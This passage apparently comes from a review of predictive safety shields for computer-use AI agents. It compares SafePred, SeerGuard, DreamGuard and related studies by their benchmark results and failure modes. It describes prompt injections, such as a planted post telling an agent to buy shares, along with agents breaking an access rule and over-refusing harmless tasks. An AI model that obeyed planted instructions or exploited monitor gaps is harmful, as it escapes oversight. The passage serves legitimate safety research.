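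Software also has no numerical measure of how close an action is to failure. A car gets measurably closer to a wall before hitting it, but an email to the wrong person may differ from a safe one by a single letter in the address. Some of the shields below compute risk scores, but these are estimates by a model or summaries of broken rules, not measured distances.

Simulated checks are easier in software because the agent can usually wait several seconds for a check, and engineers can sometimes try an action in a copy of the system first.

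### Describing the consequences in words

SafePred uses a general-purpose language model as its world model. For each proposed action, it does the following:

1. The world model receives a text version of the screen, the action, the task, the current plan, up to seven earlier steps and a list of safety rules.
2. It writes a short-term prediction of how the screen will change, and a long-term prediction of whether the action will advance the task, create an obstacle that can't be undone or lead away from the goal.
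3. It lists the rules that these outcomes would break, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score.
4. If the score is within the limit, the agent acts. Otherwise, it receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action, which goes through the same check.

Chen and colleagues consider step-by-step rollouts unreliable on screens that change unexpectedly or that an attacker can manipulate, so their long-term prediction is a general forecast without simulated steps. The published algorithm limits the number of attempts but doesn't define what the agent does if they all fail. In a robot, a backup policy would take over at that point.

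The main experiments used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. The OS-Harm benchmark covers desktop tasks, and WASP covers websites containing *prompt injections*, instructions that an attacker plants for the agent to follow. HarmonyGuard, the strongest comparison method, checks an agent's actions against rules without predicting their consequences.

| Shield | OS-Harm: rules kept | OS-Harm: tasks completed | WASP: rules kept | WASP: tasks completed |
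|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 55% | 63% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 93% | 76% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 98% | 98% |

The evidence is weakest for delayed harm, which SafePred was designed to prevent. The percentages for OS-Harm correspond to 100 tasks, 44 of them with long-term risks. The agent kept the rules in 41 of those 44 without a shield and in all of them with SafePred. The paper gives the agent's completion rate with SafePred as 35 per cent for the 44 tasks, the same as for all 100. But the agent completed 43 per cent of the other 56, or 24 tasks, so it can have completed only 11 of the 44, or 25 per cent. Without a shield, it completed 10 of the 44.

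The results also depended on the world model. With the best two of six models, the agent completed 35 and 38 per cent of the OS-Harm tasks. With the other four, it completed 19 to 24 per cent, about the same as without a shield, although it followed the rules more often. Chen and colleagues found that weaker models often misclassified reasonable exploration as high-risk.

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety check for agents that operate phones. A model with 8 billion parameters first screens the user's instruction. Before each action, it uses the screenshot to predict the next screen, which it describes in words, and labels the action safe or unsafe. If the label is unsafe, the task ends. The model predicts only one step ahead and gives no risk score.

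The benchmark, MobileSafetyBench, has 150 high-risk tasks, which an agent should refuse, and 100 low-risk ones. Yu and colleagues combine the results into weighted scores. Solving those scores for the underlying rates gives the following figures:

| Agent | High-risk tasks completed, without → with SeerGuard | Low-risk tasks completed, without → with SeerGuard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% → 13% | 92% → 65% |
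| Gemini-3.1 | 46% → 16% | 93% → 69% |
| Qwen3-VL | 43% → 13% | 42% → 34% |

SeerGuard prevented about two thirds of the harmful completions, but GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3.1 lost about a quarter of the harmless tasks. A false alarm matters more with SeerGuard because it ends the task, whereas SafePred lets the agent try again.

Checking actions was much more effective than screening instructions. With Qwen3-VL as the agent, instruction screening alone reduced high-risk completions from 43 to 38 per cent, and the action check alone reduced them to 13 per cent. Only 14 of the 150 high-risk tasks had an openly dangerous instruction. In the others, the danger appeared on the screen, such as a post in a photo app telling the agent to buy 100 shares.

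Yu and colleagues trained their model on 148,000 examples. Recordings of risky phone use are scarce, so they added general safety texts and invented descriptions of risky actions. The training mainly reduced false alarms, lowering the share of low-risk tasks the model refused from 29 to 17 per cent. Without the training, the model let through 14 per cent of high-risk tasks, only slightly more than with it.

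### Predicting a latent state instead

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Dreamer design to text. An unmodified language model converts each observation and action into 2,560 numbers. A small recurrent world model tracks the run so far and predicts the latent state after the proposed action.

Two prediction heads score this state. One estimates whether the action is hazardous, and the other estimates whether the run is heading towards a hazard. The second head is meant for hazards that develop through routine-looking steps, such as when an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and later creates a public link. The second head's training target is 1 for the hazardous action and the step before it, about 0.51 two steps before and 0.26 three steps before. This trains DreamGuard to recognize danger up to three steps away, although it simulates only one step.

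The shield blocks an action if the first score is above a threshold. It also averages recent scores from the second head, combines them with the first score and puts the action on hold if the result is too high. Either decision interrupts the run, and DreamGuard doesn't propose a safer action.

Lin and colleagues set both thresholds by conformal prediction, using the highest score from each of a set of safe runs. As with UNISafe, this limits false alarms but not false clearances. For their live test, they chose a setting that allows false alarms in up to 60 per cent of safe runs, so even the limit on false alarms was weak.

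DreamGuard was trained on SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risks build up gradually. On new runs from that benchmark, it intervened in 96 per cent of unsafe runs and 4 per cent of safe ones. On three other benchmarks, with the same thresholds, it intervened in 74 to 77 per cent of unsafe runs and 10 to 29 per cent of safe ones.

These tests used recorded runs. In the live test, GPT-5.1 used simulated tools in 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases.

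| Shield | Unsafe cases handled safely | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 94% |
| SafePred | 42% | 67% |
| TS-Guard | 67% | 90% |
| DreamGuard | 73% | 90% |

DreamGuard did best, but 13 of the 48 unsafe cases still went wrong. It beat TS-Guard, a model trained to judge actions without predicting their consequences, by only three cases. SafePred did far worse than in its own paper, where the agent, the tasks and the measure of safety were all different. A high score on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to performance on another.

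DreamGuard averaged 25 milliseconds per check, compared with 7 to 19 seconds for SafePred in the same study. Lin and colleagues also tested a version of DreamGuard that scored the current latent state instead of the predicted one. On one benchmark, this version caught 76 per cent of unsafe runs, against 77 per cent for the full system, but its false alarm rate was 25 per cent, against 10 per cent. In that test, prediction helped mainly by reducing false alarms.

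### How well language models simulate software

*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as simulators of computer use. The models had to identify the next state, match the plan of a complete procedure and recognize when a task passes a milestone. The paper concludes that language models can't reliably simulate software over long horizons. They can hallucinate, for instance, a menu item the program doesn't have, and they rely on fixed training data that may be out of date. As in other world models, these errors compound over a long rollout.

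*R-WoM* addresses this problem by looking up tutorials and giving them to the simulator. This increased performance by up to 23.4 per cent on part of the OSWorld benchmark and 16.3 per cent on part of WebArena. These gains are relative, so a success rate of 20 per cent would rise to about 25 per cent at most. They were measured on ordinary tasks and don't show how many dangers the simulator misses.

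Clicking a button usually changes only a small part of the screen. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) therefore divides prediction for desktop office software into two stages. One model describes in words what will change, and another draws the new screen, leaving the rest unchanged. SeerGuard omits the drawing. A shield depends mainly on the description, because an image can be correct almost everywhere and still show the wrong recipient.

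Yu and colleagues tested SeerGuard's predictions with yes-or-no questions about the next phone screen. Its model answered 76 per cent correctly, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 83 per cent for people. The model therefore gets about a quarter of the questions wrong when predicting the result of a single action, though not every error affects safety.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested how well seven language models predict whether an agent's proposed action, or a particular later one, would break a safety rule. They used recorded runs from HarnessAudit, where agents must respect limits on tools and data, and IS-Bench, which simulates household tasks. The later action was at most five actions after the proposed one in HarnessAudit and at most two after it in IS-Bench.

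Many models had high overall accuracy but missed a large share of the risky actions. Accuracy can be high despite these misses because most actions are harmless. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a model that never gives a warning is 95 per cent accurate. Several models also detected far fewer risks beyond the first action, partly because a model has to predict what the agent will do next as well as the consequences. Bastani's shield avoids this problem by simulating a known backup policy.

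### Wrong predictions and wrong judgements

A shield can clear a harmful action because it predicts the wrong outcome, or because it predicts the right outcome and judges it acceptable. No study found so far counts how many wrongly cleared actions come from each cause. In SafePred and SeerGuard, one model produces both the prediction and the judgement, which makes the two causes hard to separate. To tell them apart, researchers could run each wrongly cleared action in a copy of the system and give the judge the true outcome. If the judge then refused the action, the error came from the prediction.

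A comparison by Yu and colleagues suggests that a model that predicts better isn't necessarily better at recognizing unsafe behaviour. MobileWorld is a version of Qwen3-VL trained to predict phone screens but not to recognize risks. It answered 71 per cent of the questions about the next screen correctly, compared with 70 per cent for the original model. But it recognized only 51 per cent of unsafe runs, while the original recognized 64 per cent.

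*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) reports a manual analysis of more than 30 simulations by the *R-WoM* system. Some failures occurred because the agent had proposed no good action for the judge to choose. In others, the simulated descriptions were wrong or left out too much. The analysis comes close to separating these causes, but it does not count how many failures each caused, and it covers unfinished tasks rather than failures to refuse unsafe actions.

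Zhao and colleagues replaced predictions with real outcomes by executing each proposed action in a copy of the HarnessAudit environment and checking the result against the safety rules. On a scale from 0 to 100, the safety score of Gemini-3.7-Flash rose from 72.2 to 82.4. The scores of Qwen3.5-27B (85.1 to 84.7) and GLM-5.3-Flash (74.5 to 73.8) barely changed. Errors in predicting the next outcome may explain many of Gemini's violations but few of the other two models'. The experiment can't separate prediction from judgement, because the check supplied both the true outcome and a new assessment of it. It also tested only one action at a time, so it could miss a harmless-looking step that prepares a later violation.

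The same study compared agents without a shield, agents that could optionally consult a world model, and agents that had to pass a check before acting. In HarnessAudit, mandatory checks raised the safety scores of all four agents by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but two of them completed noticeably less of their tasks. In IS-Bench, the proportion of tasks completed safely rose from 20 to 33 per cent for Gemini-3.7-Flash and fell for the other three agents. With the checks, the models processed 6.3 times as much text in HarnessAudit and 3.2 times as much in IS-Bench.

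Letting agents choose whether to consult the world model changed their HarnessAudit safety scores by between −3.4 and +2.6 points. Differences of this size are hard to interpret, because three baseline scores for unshielded Qwen3.5-27B ranged from 76.8 to 78.8. Some agents treated a prediction of zero risk as confirmation. One agent consulted the world model about a compliance report, received a risk score of zero and filed the report, breaking an access rule.

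A shield can get a high safety score even when its predictions are bad, because an agent that can do very little breaks few rules. When Zhao and colleagues reversed the predictions, so that the shield blocked actions it had classified as safe and allowed those it had classified as risky, Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1, but its task completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7.

In one IS-Bench run, the world model correctly predicted a hazard but underestimated its risk. An agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The shield blocked the action and advised switching the strip off first, but the simulated strip had no switch that the agent could use. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model still identified the strip as live, but classed the hazard as manageable and assigned a risk of 0.45, below the limit of 0.7. The shield let the agent pour,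 and the run failed the safety check.
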